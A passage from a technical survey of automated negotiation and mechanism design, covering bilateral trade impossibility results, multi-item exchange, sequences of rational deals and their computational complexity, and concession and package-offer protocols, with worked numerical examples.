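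$$\int_{1/4}^{1}x(1-x)\,dx=\frac{9}{64},$$

about 84% of the possible 1/6. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

In one simple protocol, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same moment, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

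The buyer and seller would both do better if both were honest, as *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* points out, with an average gain of 0.083 each instead of 0.070. But if only the buyer is honest, the seller can do better still. A seller whose value is 0.4 expects to gain 0.09 if it names that value. If it asks for 0.6, it loses the sale to some buyers but gets a better price from the others, and expects to gain 0.12.

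Designers who relax one requirement can meet the rest. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found protocols that need no subsidy and lead agents to report honestly and trade efficiently, but some agents expect to lose by taking part once they know their own values. Such a protocol might suit a platform whose users sign up before they know what they will want to trade. A profit-seeking broker makes things worse. When values are uniformly distributed, the broker earns most by allowing trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which loses half the possible gains from trade.

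The theorem also requires that values can fall anywhere in an interval. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This is no longer true if there is even a small chance of each value in between.

An agent can also lie about its disagreement value, for example by inventing a rival offer. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies agents that keep only this value private and both know that some deal beats no deal. If they can divide a fixed sum in any way, then under any protocol that always ends in an optimal deal, the division cannot depend on the disagreement values. The agents always reach a deal and so never use their alternatives, which means that if a better alternative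 earned a larger share, every agent would claim to have one. Nash's solution does depend on disagreement values, so a protocol cannot just ask agents for them and apply his rule.

### How much private information can cost

The 84% figure holds only for uniform values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the worst case for one item. For any independent distributions of the two values, the best protocol that needs no subsidy secures at least half of the possible gains on average, and for some distributions it secures barely more than half. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 32% and 74%.

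Getting only half of the gains matters less when the seller already values the item highly. Total value includes what the item is worth to a seller that keeps it, and *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) cites a result that the best protocol always secures about 89% of this total.

For bundles, the relevant result is that of Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, who extended the guarantee of one half to many items at once. It also applies to two agents bargaining over any finite list of agreements. They treat each agreement as a separate trade, of which the agents may carry out at most one. One agent acts as the buyer and the other as the seller. For an agreement a that would bring them gains g₁(a) and g₂(a), they set

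$$\text{value}=K+g_1(a),\qquad \text{cost}=K-g_2(a),$$

where K is a constant large enough to keep both numbers from being negative. The value minus the cost is then the total gain from the agreement. In the four-item example, the list would contain the 15 allocations other than no deal. Since the gains can be any numbers at all, complements cause no difficulty.

This guarantee requires money, and it requires the two agents' preferences to be independent. It also holds only on average, so a particular pair of agents may still miss its best deal. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a suitable protocol exists but don't work out its rules, which would depend on how likely each possible set of preferences is. When the agents' values are correlated, the guarantee fails even with one item. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* cites a proof that no protocol with balanced payments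 then secures any fixed share of the gains.

### Several types of goods and no money

Exchange without money can work well when each agent owns one house and wants one house. Every agent points to the owner of the house it likes best. At least one loop of agents forms. The agents in it trade houses and leave, and the others repeat the procedure. If no agent is indifferent between two houses, the result is acceptable and Pareto-optimal, and honesty is the best choice for each agent whatever the others do.

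Konishi, Quint and Wako (2001), in *On the Shapley-Scarf Economy*, let agents trade several types of goods, such as houses and cars, with each agent owning one of each type. Many of the good properties of the market with one type of good disappear, even if all values are additive and no agent is ever indifferent. In some markets, every outcome leaves some group of agents able to do better by trading among themselves. Feng (2023), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, credits Konishi, Quint and Wako with the result that no protocol can always give an acceptable, Pareto-optimal outcome and also make honesty the best choice whatever the others do.

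For example, suppose two agents each have an office and a parking space, and they can swap either or both. Each agent values a bundle at the sum of the values of its items.

| What they swap | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Offices | 2 | 2 |
| Parking spaces | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

Two outcomes are acceptable and Pareto-optimal: swapping only the offices, and swapping both the offices and the parking spaces. If the protocol would choose the offices alone, agent 1 can claim that it would lose from that swap but gain from swapping both. Swapping both would then appear to be the only acceptable, Pareto-optimal outcome, so the protocol would have to choose it, and agent 1 would gain 3 instead of 2. If the protocol would choose to swap both, agent 2 can claim that it would lose 3 by giving up its parking space. The protocol would then have to swap only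 the offices, and agent 2 would gain 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin between the two outcomes doesn't help, since either agent could lie to make its preferred outcome certain.

Feng finds protocols that preserve honesty and acceptability but achieve only weaker kinds of efficiency, which concern one type of good at a time or exchanges between pairs of agents. With two agents, one such approach is to decide on each type of good separately and swap it only if both agents want to, so neither can gain by lying. But suppose agent 1 gains 3 from swapping offices and loses 1 from swapping parking spaces, while agent 2 loses 1 from the office swap and gains 3 from the parking swap. If they decide separately, they swap nothing, although swapping both would leave each agent better off by 2.

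Agreeing on the rules in advance does not remove the problem either. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, considered agents that settle how they will share the gains before they learn their own preferences. Even then, the best rules that keep agents honest generally lead to some outcomes that both agents would want to change. Letting the agents renegotiate those outcomes afterwards would weaken the penalty that keeps them honest.

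### Rationing claims over many decisions

In the cases so far, demand for several items has made honesty harder. Having many similar decisions can make it easier, because agents can limit how often each of them claims to care strongly. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007), agents face many independent copies of the same decision problem, and each agent must report each kind of preference as often as the underlying distribution predicts.

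For example, suppose two agents have to divide 20 items without money, and each item is worth 1 or 3 to each agent, with equal probability. If they had to decide about one item alone, both would always claim that it was worth 3. A coin toss would do just as well, and the total value would average 2 per item, or 40 for all 20. Now let each agent mark exactly ten items as worth 3. An item goes to the agent that marked it, and a coin decides if both did or neither did. If an agent knows nothing about where the other's marks will fall, marking an item raises the agent's chance of getting it from 1/4 to 3/4. With only ten marks, the agent does best to mark items it values at 3 before items it values at 1.

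The total then averages 48.2 out of a possible 50. The agents lose the rest because their preferences don't match the quota exactly. An agent with 12 valuable items, for instance, has to leave two of them unmarked. With 2,000 items, the average shortfall drops from 0.09 per item to 0.009.

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in general that the loss caused by private preferences becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound on how many false reports agents make. The corrected bound is looser but still implies that the fraction of lies goes to zero, so the main theorem still holds. For haggling between two agents, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a modified protocol under which the loss shrinks exponentially and unwanted trades disappear in the limit.

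These protocols depend on the strong assumptions that the copies are independent and that whoever sets the quotas knows the distribution of preferences. A single negotiation over four different items, some of them complements, has no repetition and no obvious quota.

### When both sides know the total gain

Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, removed the need for someone to set quotas. In their main example, Alice owns four rugs, each worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to Bob. Both know that each of the four combinations of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows which rugs the other values highly. If they traded a single rug, with all four combinations equally likely, even the best protocol would lose about 5% of the possible gains. With four rugs, both know that the best deal sells Bob three of them, for a total gain of 2 + 10 + 2 = 14.

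The outcome depends on the offers they can make. If they haggle over a separate price for each rug, every equilibrium is inefficient. For example, Alice may have two rugs that are worth nothing to her, one of which Bob values at 2 and the other at 10. To sell both at once, she would have to price each at no more than 2, because she doesn't know which one Bob values more. She prefers to ask for more, sell Bob the rug he values at 10 and negotiate over the other later, but the delay wastes some of the gain from trade.

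Under a protocol for whole deals, Alice instead states what each rug is worth to her and how much she wants to gain overall. If Bob accepts, he chooses which rugs to buy and pays her stated values for them plus the gain she asked for. He keeps the rest of the gain, so he picks the rugs that create the largest total gain. If he rejects the offer, it is his turn to make one of the same kind.

Alice has no reason to misstate her values. She and Bob can gain at most 14 in total, and Bob refuses any offer that gives him less than he could expect from making the next offer himself. Alice can therefore get at most 14 minus that amount, and an honest offer already achieves this. If the value of a deal falls by 10% for both of them with each round of delay, she gains 7.37 and Bob gains 6.63, with a price of 15.37 for the three rugs.

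Jackson and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this protocol, the agents agree at once and realize the whole gain. The same is true if an offer names a price for every possible combination of items, although for 20 rugs that takes over a million prices, against 21 numbers for the protocol above. The theorem assumes:

- There are two agents, who can pay each other.
- Each item has finitely many possible values, and values add up across items (Jackson and colleagues say that additivity is not essential).
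- Both agents know the highest possible total gain, which is the same for every combination of preferences that can occur.
- Waiting is costly, and both know how costly it is for each of them.

If the agents know the total only roughly, many other equilibria appear, supported by extreme beliefs about what an unexpected offer reveals. Jackson and colleagues recover the efficient result by assuming that agents occasionally make mistakes. They also come close to the efficient result without money if there are enough items.

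In the four-item example, suppose the agents could use money and both knew that the best deal would add 12 to their total value. Agent 1 could send its value formula and ask for a gain of 6. Agent 2 would then find that its best choice was the swap, with no payment in either direction.

These results contradict the impossibility theorems much less than they seem to, because the theorems rest on different assumptions. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the traders have independent values and don't know whether any gain exists. Alice and Bob know the size of the gain, and their values are not independent. If Alice values a pair of rugs at 0, for example, she can infer that Bob values exactly one of them at 10. With many independent items, the average gain per item becomes predictable, so the certainty in the example is a reasonable simplification of a large negotiation.

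The impossibility result for several types of goods applies when honesty must be best whatever the other agents do, and the outcome must be exactly optimal every time. Jackson and Sonnenschein require only that honesty be best on average, given what an agent expects of the others, and that the outcome be close to optimal. In the office example, lying is risky for agent 1 if it doesn't know agent 2's preferences. If agent 2 refuses to swap parking spaces on any terms, agent 1 loses the office swap as well.

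None of the features that the positive results rely on are present when agents negotiate only once over a few dissimilar items, without money and without knowing how much there is to gain.

### People also miss deals that both sides want

Laboratory studies show that human negotiators can miss joint gains without anyone lying. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often settle on outcomes that fail to act on interests they share. For example, if an employer and a new recruit both want an early start date but each assumes the other wants a late one, they may compromise on a date in the middle that neither likes.

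In Thompson and Hastie (1990), *Social perception in negotiation*, a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice that their interests on some issue were completely compatible, and accepted worse deals as a result. Those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. Overlooking compatible interests appeared to be unrelated to believing that one side's gain must always be the other's loss, so a negotiator who understands that trade-offs are possible may still miss a point on which both sides agree.

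These are errors of judgment, and a program that compares both agents' true preferences would not make them. Evidence on whether people can find good bundles when their preferences are private is more encouraging. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people bargain over both the price and the set of issues to include in a deal. The bargainers often settled on the efficient set despite lacking information about individual issues, but beneficial agreements depended heavily on being able to make offers for several issues together. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, by Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), combines the theory of known total gains with laboratory experiments and reports that efficient trade is possible if the protocol allows sufficiently rich offers.

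In a study by Bochet and colleagues, more information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire by encouraging bargainers to take greater risks.

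## Can a series of small exchanges reach the best allocation?

Agents can start from what they own and trade step by step, with each agent accepting only trades that benefit it. An agent only has to compare the bundle it has with the bundle it would get, and it can stop at any time without being worse off than at the start. But the agents can get stuck at an allocation that no small trade improves, even though a much better one exists.

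### Small trades in the four-item example

The starting allocation in the four-item example, where each agent holds a pair of items worth 4 to it, is a trap of this kind. None of the four possible one-for-one swaps gives either agent the pair that carries its bonus, and each swap leaves both agents with pairs worth only 3 to them. The agents also can't agree on a price for a single item, because the seller would lose 2 and the buyer would gain only 1.

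Without money, the only trade that helps both agents is the full swap. With money, they can also reach the same allocation by selling one pair at a time. Agent 2 first buys w and x for 7. Agent 1 loses 4 in value and agent 2 gains 10, so each is better off by 3. Agent 1 then buys y and z for 7, and each agent gains another 3. The two payments cancel out, and each agent ends up with a bundle worth 10 to it.

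### Types of deal

In 1998 Tuomas Sandholm, who studied agents that pass tasks to one another, sorted deals into types:

- In a one-item deal, one agent passes a single item to another.
- In a cluster deal, one agent passes several items to another.
- In a swap deal, two agents exchange one item each.
- In a multiagent deal, any number of agents take part, and each passes at most one item to each of the others.
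- A combined deal can move any number of items between any number of agents.

Each of the four simpler types of deal can improve some allocations that the other three cannot, and there are suboptimal allocations that none of the four can improve. Without money, the four-item example is one of these, because improving it takes the full swap, which is a combined deal.

Simple deals are attractive because there are far fewer of them to consider. Suppose three agents hold three items each:

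| Deals allowed | Number of possible deals |
|---|---|
| One item | 18 |
| Up to two items | 162 |
| Any number of items, but only two agents | 189 |
| Any deal | 19,682 |

Limiting the number of agents helps less when ownership is uneven. If one agent holds all nine items, the number of possible two-agent deals rises to 1,022 (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2006, *Tractable Negotiation in Tree-structured Domains*).

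### Why unrestricted deals always reach the best allocation

Endriss and colleagues call a deal with payments rational if every agent involved gains from it after paying or being paid. They show that a deal can meet this condition exactly when it raises the total value. If every agent gains, the gains add up to a higher total, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if the total rises, the agents can share the increase equally. Each agent then pays

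$$\text{payment}=\text{its own change in value}-\frac{\text{increase in total value}}{\text{number of agents}},$$

where a negative payment means that the agent receives money. For example, if a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 7, the total rises by 3, so the buyer pays 7 − 1.5 = 5.5.

Any sequence of rational deals ends at an allocation with the highest total value, a result Sandholm first proved for tasks. The total rises with every deal and there are finitely many allocations, so the agents must eventually stop. They can't stop below the highest total, because moving straight to the best allocation would still be a rational deal.

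The theorem is useful because it shows that every sequence of deals reaches the best allocation. It is unsurprising that some sequence does, since a single unrestricted deal could reach it at once. No early deal, however badly chosen, can prevent the agents from reaching the best allocation later, and agents that run out of time keep the gains they have made.

The theorem assumes that the agents find a rational deal whenever one exists, which can take a lot of computing and communication. They also need enough cash. Agent 2 needs the 7 to pay for w and x before it sells anything, although the payments cancel out in the end.

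When agents cannot use money, Endriss and colleagues allow any deal that leaves nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. By the same argument, every sequence of such deals ends at a Pareto-optimal allocation. Agents have to accept deals that leave them neither better nor worse off, because otherwise an agent might keep an item that is worthless to it but useful to someone else.

This guarantee is weaker. If the owner of a single item values it at 4 and another agent values it at 7, the owner keeps it. Early deals can also settle how the gains are divided. In Nash's barter example, Bill could offer the exchange that gives him the whole gain. Jack would accept under this rule, and no later deal could help Jack without hurting Bill.

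Agents could also accept deals for reasons other than their own gain. Endriss and colleagues prove that if agents make exactly those deals that raise the value held by the deal's worst-off participant, they always end at an allocation where the worst-off agent overall has as much value as possible. If agent 1 owned all four items in the example and there were no money, it would refuse every deal under the selfish rule, but under this rule the agents would eventually reach an allocation worth 10 to each. No such rule works for envy, because a trade between two agents can make a third envious.

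### Why almost any deal can be necessary

If the agents rule out some kinds of deal, the guarantee no longer holds. In the full swap example, suppose instead that every item is worth 1 to both agents. Agent 1 gets an extra 0.5 if its bundle is exactly y and z, and agent 2 gets an extra 0.5 if its bundle is exactly w and x or exactly y and z. The starting allocation has a total value of 4.5, and the full swap raises it to 5. Every other allocation has a total of 4, so the full swap is the only rational deal, even with payments.

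Endriss and colleagues construct preferences that make almost any chosen deal necessary for reaching the best allocation. They give every agent a small bonus for the bundle it would hold after the deal. They give the same bonus for the bundle held before the deal to every agent except one whose bundle would change. The new allocation then yields every bonus, the old one yields all but one, and no other allocation does better than the old one. Almost any deal can also be necessary when agents don't use money, even if they only distinguish between bundles that are good enough and bundles that are not.

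The theorem does not cover deals that can be split into separate deals between separate groups of agents. For example, agent 1 might pass an item to agent 2 while agent 3 passes one to agent 4. If the two transfers together raise the total, at least one of them must raise it by itself, so the agents can begin with that one.

Some necessary deals involve more than two agents. In an example from Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, in *Simple Negotiation Schemes for Agents with Simple Preferences*, three agents each want exactly one item, and any bundle of two or three items is worth nothing to them:

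| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Holds at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | b |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | c |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | a |

Suppose three agents each hold their second choice among three items, for a total value of 12. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 2 gets its favourite and gains 1, but agent 1 loses 4, so no payment between them can make both better off. The other two pairs face the same problem. If agent 1 gives its item to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 1, all at once, each gets its favourite and the total rises to 15. Endriss (2006) uses a circular trade of this kind in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* to argue that negotiations sometimes need more than two parties. House owners who trade their houses in a loop make the same kind of deal.

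### When one item at a time is enough

When values are additive and agents can pay each other, one-item deals always reach the highest total value. The total is then the sum of each item's value to its current owner. If the total could be higher, some item must belong to an agent that values it less than another agent does, and selling it to that other agent is a rational deal.

Without money, additive values do not guarantee that one-item deals reach the highest total, as in the case where two agents could only agree to swap offices and parking spaces together. One-item deals do reach it if every item is worth either 0 or 1 to every agent, because an agent that values an item at 0 loses nothing by giving it to one that values it at 1. Chevaleyre and colleagues extend this result to cases where everyone who likes an item gives it the same value and everyone who dislikes it gives it the same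 negative value.

With payments, one-item deals cannot be guaranteed to reach the highest total value for any class of preferences that includes all the additive ones and at least one other. If one agent's values are not additive, there are always additive values for two other agents, and a starting allocation, for which no sequence of rational deals between two agents at a time reaches the highest total, even if each deal can include any number of items.

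For example, suppose a manufacturer values either of two components at 1 and the pair at 5. Two dealers own one component each, and both dealers value each component at 2. The components' total value is 4, but it would be 5 if the manufacturer had both. Buying one component would cost the manufacturer at least 2 and bring it only 1, and the dealers gain nothing by trading with each other, so reaching the better allocation requires a single deal among all three.

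Substitutes cause the same problem. Suppose a courier needs only one van, so it values van A, van B, or both together at 6. The courier owns van A. Agent 2 owns van B, values it at 2, and has no use for van A. Agent 3 values van A at 3 and has no use for van B. If the courier takes van B and passes van A to agent 3, the total value rises from 8 to 9. But if the courier buys van B first, it pays for a van that adds no value, and if it sells van A first, it gives up a van it values at 6 for a payment of at most 3.

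One-item deals can still succeed with some preferences that are not additive. If two agents each want just one of two items and don't mind which, an agent that holds both can sell one. However, Chevaleyre and colleagues show that no condition on each agent's preferences identifies exactly the cases in which one-item deals work. These deals may work when all the agents have one kind of preference, and when they all have another, yet fail when agents of both kinds negotiate together.

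### When small bundles are enough

Many applications fall between additive values and arbitrary ones. Suppose the items can be sorted into the same groups of at most k for every agent, and combining items creates extra value only within a group. Chevaleyre and colleagues call such preferences k-separable. With payments, deals of at most k items are then enough to reach the highest total value. As with single items, if the total could be higher, the agents can raise it by reallocating the items in one group.

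The four-item example is 2-separable, with w and x in one group and y and z in the other, so the agents could reach the best allocation by trading one pair and then the other.

There can be many possible deals even when each involves at most k items, so Chevaleyre and colleagues looked for preferences that allow a simpler procedure. In tree-structured preferences, any two groups of items that carry value either share no items or are nested one inside the other. For example, if one agent values the pair w and x and another values the set w, x, y and z, then no agent can value the pair x and y.

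Their protocol works up from small groups of items to large ones. In the first round, the agents trade single items and ignore the extra value that comes from combinations. In the next round, they trade only pairs and take the extra value of pairs into account, and so on. Each deal leaves one agent with all the items in one group.

Suppose agent 3 owns two items that it values at 11 together and at nothing separately, agent 1 values one of them at 10, and agent 2 values the other at 10. Normally, agent 3 would refuse to sell either item alone, because it would lose 11 and the buyer would gain only 10. In the first round, agent 3 ignores the value of the pair, so it sells both items, and the total value rises from 11 to 20. In the second round, the agents make no further exchanges.

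The protocol always reaches the highest total if preferences are tree-structured and all the extra values are positive. Under these conditions, agents in later rounds may need to bring a group together but never need to split one up. With 10 items and 4 agents, there are at most 76 possible deals to consider at any point, compared with more than a million without restrictions. Negative extra values can break the guarantee, because an agent may collect three items in the early rounds before taking into account that the full set harms it.

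Self-interested agents have no reason to ignore part of their values, even temporarily. In a second version, agents report their values to a central bank, which sets payments that have the same effect. The bank lends money to agents that lose in the early rounds and recovers it later. It can make a profit overall, but it has to know everyone's preferences. Agents may also leave once they have been paid, a problem Chevaleyre and colleagues did not solve.

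The method was also tested on random preferences that were not tree-structured, with 4 agents, 10 items and 8 valued groups of items per agent. It typically reached more than 95% of the highest possible total and clearly beat one-item deals when the groups were large. These were small cases with positive values only, and each average came from 20 runs.

### Long routes and hard planning

Even when small deals can reach the best allocation, it may take a great many of them. If agents accepted temporary losses, they could reach any allocation with at most one deal per item. When each deal has to raise the total value, they may need many more.

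For example, suppose agent 2 has no use for any of the items a, b and c. Agent 1 has nothing and values its possible bundles as follows:

| Bundle | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|
| c | 1 |
| b, c | 2 |
| a, b, c | 3 |
| a, b | 4 |
| any other | 0 |

The best allocation gives a and b to agent 1, which would take only two deals. But neither item is worth anything to agent 1 on its own, so a sequence of rational one-item deals can't start with either. Agent 1 has to get c, then b, then a, and finally give c back.

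*Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2011) shows that with m items, the only rational route can have a length proportional to 2<sup>m</sup>. Routes can still be exponentially long if no agent ever minds having an extra item, a condition that rules out the last step in the example. Allowing more agents into each deal doesn't solve the problem. Dunne finds cases in which k agents could finish in one deal, but would need exponentially many rational deals if at most k − 1 could take part in each, and could not finish at all if at most k − 2 could.

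It can also be hard to find out whether a route exists. Dunne and Chevaleyre prove in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning* that deciding whether rational one-item deals can lead from one given allocation to another is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than the NP-complete ones. A short proof can confirm a "yes" to an NP-complete problem, but here the obvious proof is a list of deals that may be exponentially long. A program can follow a route with little memory, because it only has to remember the current allocation and the next one.

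Dunne and Chevaleyre proved that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by turning an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a negotiation. The allocation represents the contents of the computer's memory together with a step counter, and the total value rises as the counter does. A rational route to the target allocation exists exactly when the computation reaches its goal. The proof uses only two agents, one of which values nothing, so the difficulty doesn't come from conflicting interests. The result also holds for one-for-one swaps and for one-item deals without money.

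It is easier to decide whether one-item deals always end at the highest total, whatever the starting allocation and the order of the deals. This problem is coNP-complete, even if values are 2-additive. To prove that the answer is "no", it is enough to give one allocation whose total no one-item deal can raise and another allocation with a higher total. With m items and n agents, there are only m(n − 1) one-item deals to check.

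These results assume that agents can describe their preferences compactly, for instance as short programs. They matter when agents restrict themselves to small deals. Two agents that allow any deal can move to the target in one step, so their problem is finding a good target.

A similar difficulty arises when agents care about fairness at every step instead of gains. In *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges*, Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2023) require every allocation along the way to be envy-free up to one item, meaning that if an agent prefers another's bundle, removing some single item from that bundle would end the envy. Even with two agents, it may be impossible to get from one such allocation to another, and deciding whether a route exists is PSPACE-complete in general. For two agents, a route always exists if they have identical values or if each values every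 item at either 0 or 1. For more than two agents, they prove that a route exists if both conditions hold.

### Agents that look ahead

The agents in these models are myopic, meaning they never accept even a temporary loss. In the four-item example, agents that looked ahead could do better without money. They could swap w for y, which lowers each agent's value from 4 to 3, and then x for z, which raises it to 10. After the first swap, both want the second, so neither has to trust the other to continue. With private preferences, however, neither knows beforehand that the other will want the second swap.

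Giving items away one at a time is riskier. Whatever the order, the last agent to give an item must drop from 12 to 10, so without money it would do better to stop and leave the other with a bundle worth only 1. Dunne defends myopic behaviour because an agent that accepts a loss now depends on later deals that the other side may never offer. An agent may also lack the computing power to see that an item will become useful after many more deals.

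Myopic agents also never turn down a gain in the hope of a larger one. Endriss and colleagues assume that a deal goes ahead whenever suitable payments exist, but they acknowledge that agents with private preferences may prevent it by understating their interest. In the components example, the manufacturer can pay the two dealers at most 5 in total. If each dealer holds out for 2.60, there is no deal, although all three would have gained at a price of 2.25 each.

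## How well do agents do by trading complete offers?

The exchanges in the previous section move some items and leave the rest where they are. Agents can instead make package offers, each of which settles everything at once. Most automated negotiators do this under the alternating offers protocol, which works much like haggling:

1. One agent offers a complete outcome.
2. The other agent accepts it, makes a different offer, or leaves.
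3. After a different offer, the first agent has the same three choices. This continues until one of them accepts or leaves, or a deadline passes.

If an agent accepts, the last offer becomes the agreement. Otherwise both get their disagreement values.

In the four-item example, agent 1 might open by asking for everything. Agent 2 would refuse and might ask for everything itself. Agent 1 could then ask for three items, and later for just y and z, which is the full swap. Agent 2 now has to choose between accepting a deal worth 10 to it and holding out for a better one. The agents that Faratin and colleagues studied accept an offer if it is worth more to them than the one they were about to make.

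Mohammad gives several reasons why the alternating offers protocol became standard. It is easy to understand and close to how people negotiate. The last move is enough to tell whether the talks are over and whether there is a deal. Researchers can test a new strategy against many existing ones. The protocol needs no mediator, and an agent can always leave, so it never has to accept less than its disagreement value. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues extended the protocol to more than two agents in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (2017).

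The protocol puts almost no limits on what an agent may offer, so the quality of the deal depends on the strategies.

### Conceding when both sides' preferences are known

The monotonic concession protocol, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin described for software agents, has stricter rules. Both agents make proposals at the same time. In every later round, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other agent. They reach a deal once either agent values the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks fail. The talks always end because there are finitely many outcomes and each new proposal must be better for the other agent.

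The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for who should give way. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{gain from own proposal}-\text{gain from the other's proposal}}{\text{gain from own proposal}},$$

where gains are measured from the disagreement value. The agent with the lower number concedes, by enough that the other has to concede next. Suppose the four exchanges listed earlier for Nash's barter example were the only possible ones. Bill would open with the exchange that gains him 18 and Jack nothing, and Jack with the one that gains Bill 8 and Jack 6.

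| Round | Bill's proposal (Bill's gain, Jack's gain) | Jack's proposal (Bill's gain, Jack's gain) | Bill's risk | Jack's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 0 | 8, 6 | 0.56 | 1.00 | Bill |
| 2 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Jack |
| 3 | 14, 4 | 12, 5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | Bill |
| 4 | 12, 5 | 12, 5 | 0 | 0 | agreement |

They end at Nash's solution because the agent with the lower risk, who concedes, is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. This follows from rearranging Zeuthen's inequality. In round 2, for instance, Bill's proposal has a product of 56 and Jack's has 48, so Jack concedes.

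Endriss explains how the economist John Harsanyi later justified the rule. An agent's risk is the highest probability of refusal at which it should still hold out. In round 1, Bill can take 8 for certain or hold out for 18. Holding out is worthwhile only if the probability that Jack refuses is below 10/18, or about 0.56.

The rule is not an equilibrium if both agents have the same risk just before the last step. It tells both to concede, but each would do better to stand firm while the other concedes. Letting the agents choose at random in that case restores the equilibrium, but the talks then sometimes fail. A simpler protocol avoids these failures. Each agent names one deal, and the deal with the larger product of gains wins. Each agent then does best to name its favourite among the deals with the highest product.

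The protocol requires the agents to know each other's preferences. Without Jack's values, Bill cannot calculate Jack's risk or be sure that a new proposal is better for Jack. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) notes that this requirement is not always appropriate for multi-agent systems. The protocol also excludes in advance any deal that would make either agent worse off than no deal. In the four-item example, only the swap and no deal would remain, so the agents would have nothing left to search for.

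When preferences are private, an agent can tell whether a new offer is worse for itself, but not whether it is better for the other agent. If items are complements, an offer meant as a concession can be worse for both. Suppose agent 1 has offered the swap and agent 2 has turned it down, hoping for more. Agent 1's next-best offer is to keep w and x and receive y. This lowers agent 1's value from 10 to 5 and agent 2's from 10 to 2.

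### One item at a time or everything at once

Agents that settle the four items one by one stay at 4 each, because each item already belongs to the agent that values it more when the item is considered alone. An agent can propose the swap only if the protocol allows several items in one offer.

Package offers help even when values are additive. *On Efficient Procedures for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, compares three procedures for two agents with deadlines. In the package deal, every offer covers all issues. In the simultaneous procedure, the agents split the issues into groups and negotiate the groups separately but at the same time. In the sequential procedure, they negotiate one group after another. Each issue is a pie that the agents can divide in any proportion, and the pies shrink with every round.

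The agents reason backwards from the deadline. Whoever makes the offer in the last round can ask for everything, because refusing would leave the other with nothing. In the round before, the offering agent therefore has to give the other as much as it would get by waiting, and no more. For example, suppose there are two rounds, the pies halve in size after the first, and the agents value the whole of each issue as follows:

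| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the second agent waits, it gets all three half-sized pies, worth 0.875 to it. The first agent must offer it this much while giving up as little of its own value as possible. For each unit of value the second agent gains, the first agent loses 1 on issue 1, 4 on issue 2 and 12 on issue 3. So the first agent gives away seven eighths of issue 1, keeps everything else, and gets 5.125.

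If the agents negotiate issue 3 separately from the other two, the first agent has to give up half of issue 3. It loses 1.5, while the second agent gains only 0.125. The second agent still ends up with 0.875, but the first gets just 3.75.

Fatima and colleagues prove that only the package deal always gives a Pareto-optimal outcome, and that it is the best of the three procedures for each agent. The sequential procedure is the worst, because later issues lose value while the agents settle the earlier ones.

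These results assume that values are additive and that each agent knows how the other values every issue. Only the deadlines can be private, but that alone can prevent a deal. In another of their examples, the first agent must finish in round 1 and believes there is a 90% chance that the second must too. If it asks for everything, which is worth 3 to it, it can expect 2.7. A package that would also satisfy an opponent able to wait would leave it with 2.325. So it asks for everything, with a 10% chance that both agents end up with nothing. The package deal is Pareto-optimal only when the agents reach a deal.

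### The cost of computing the best package

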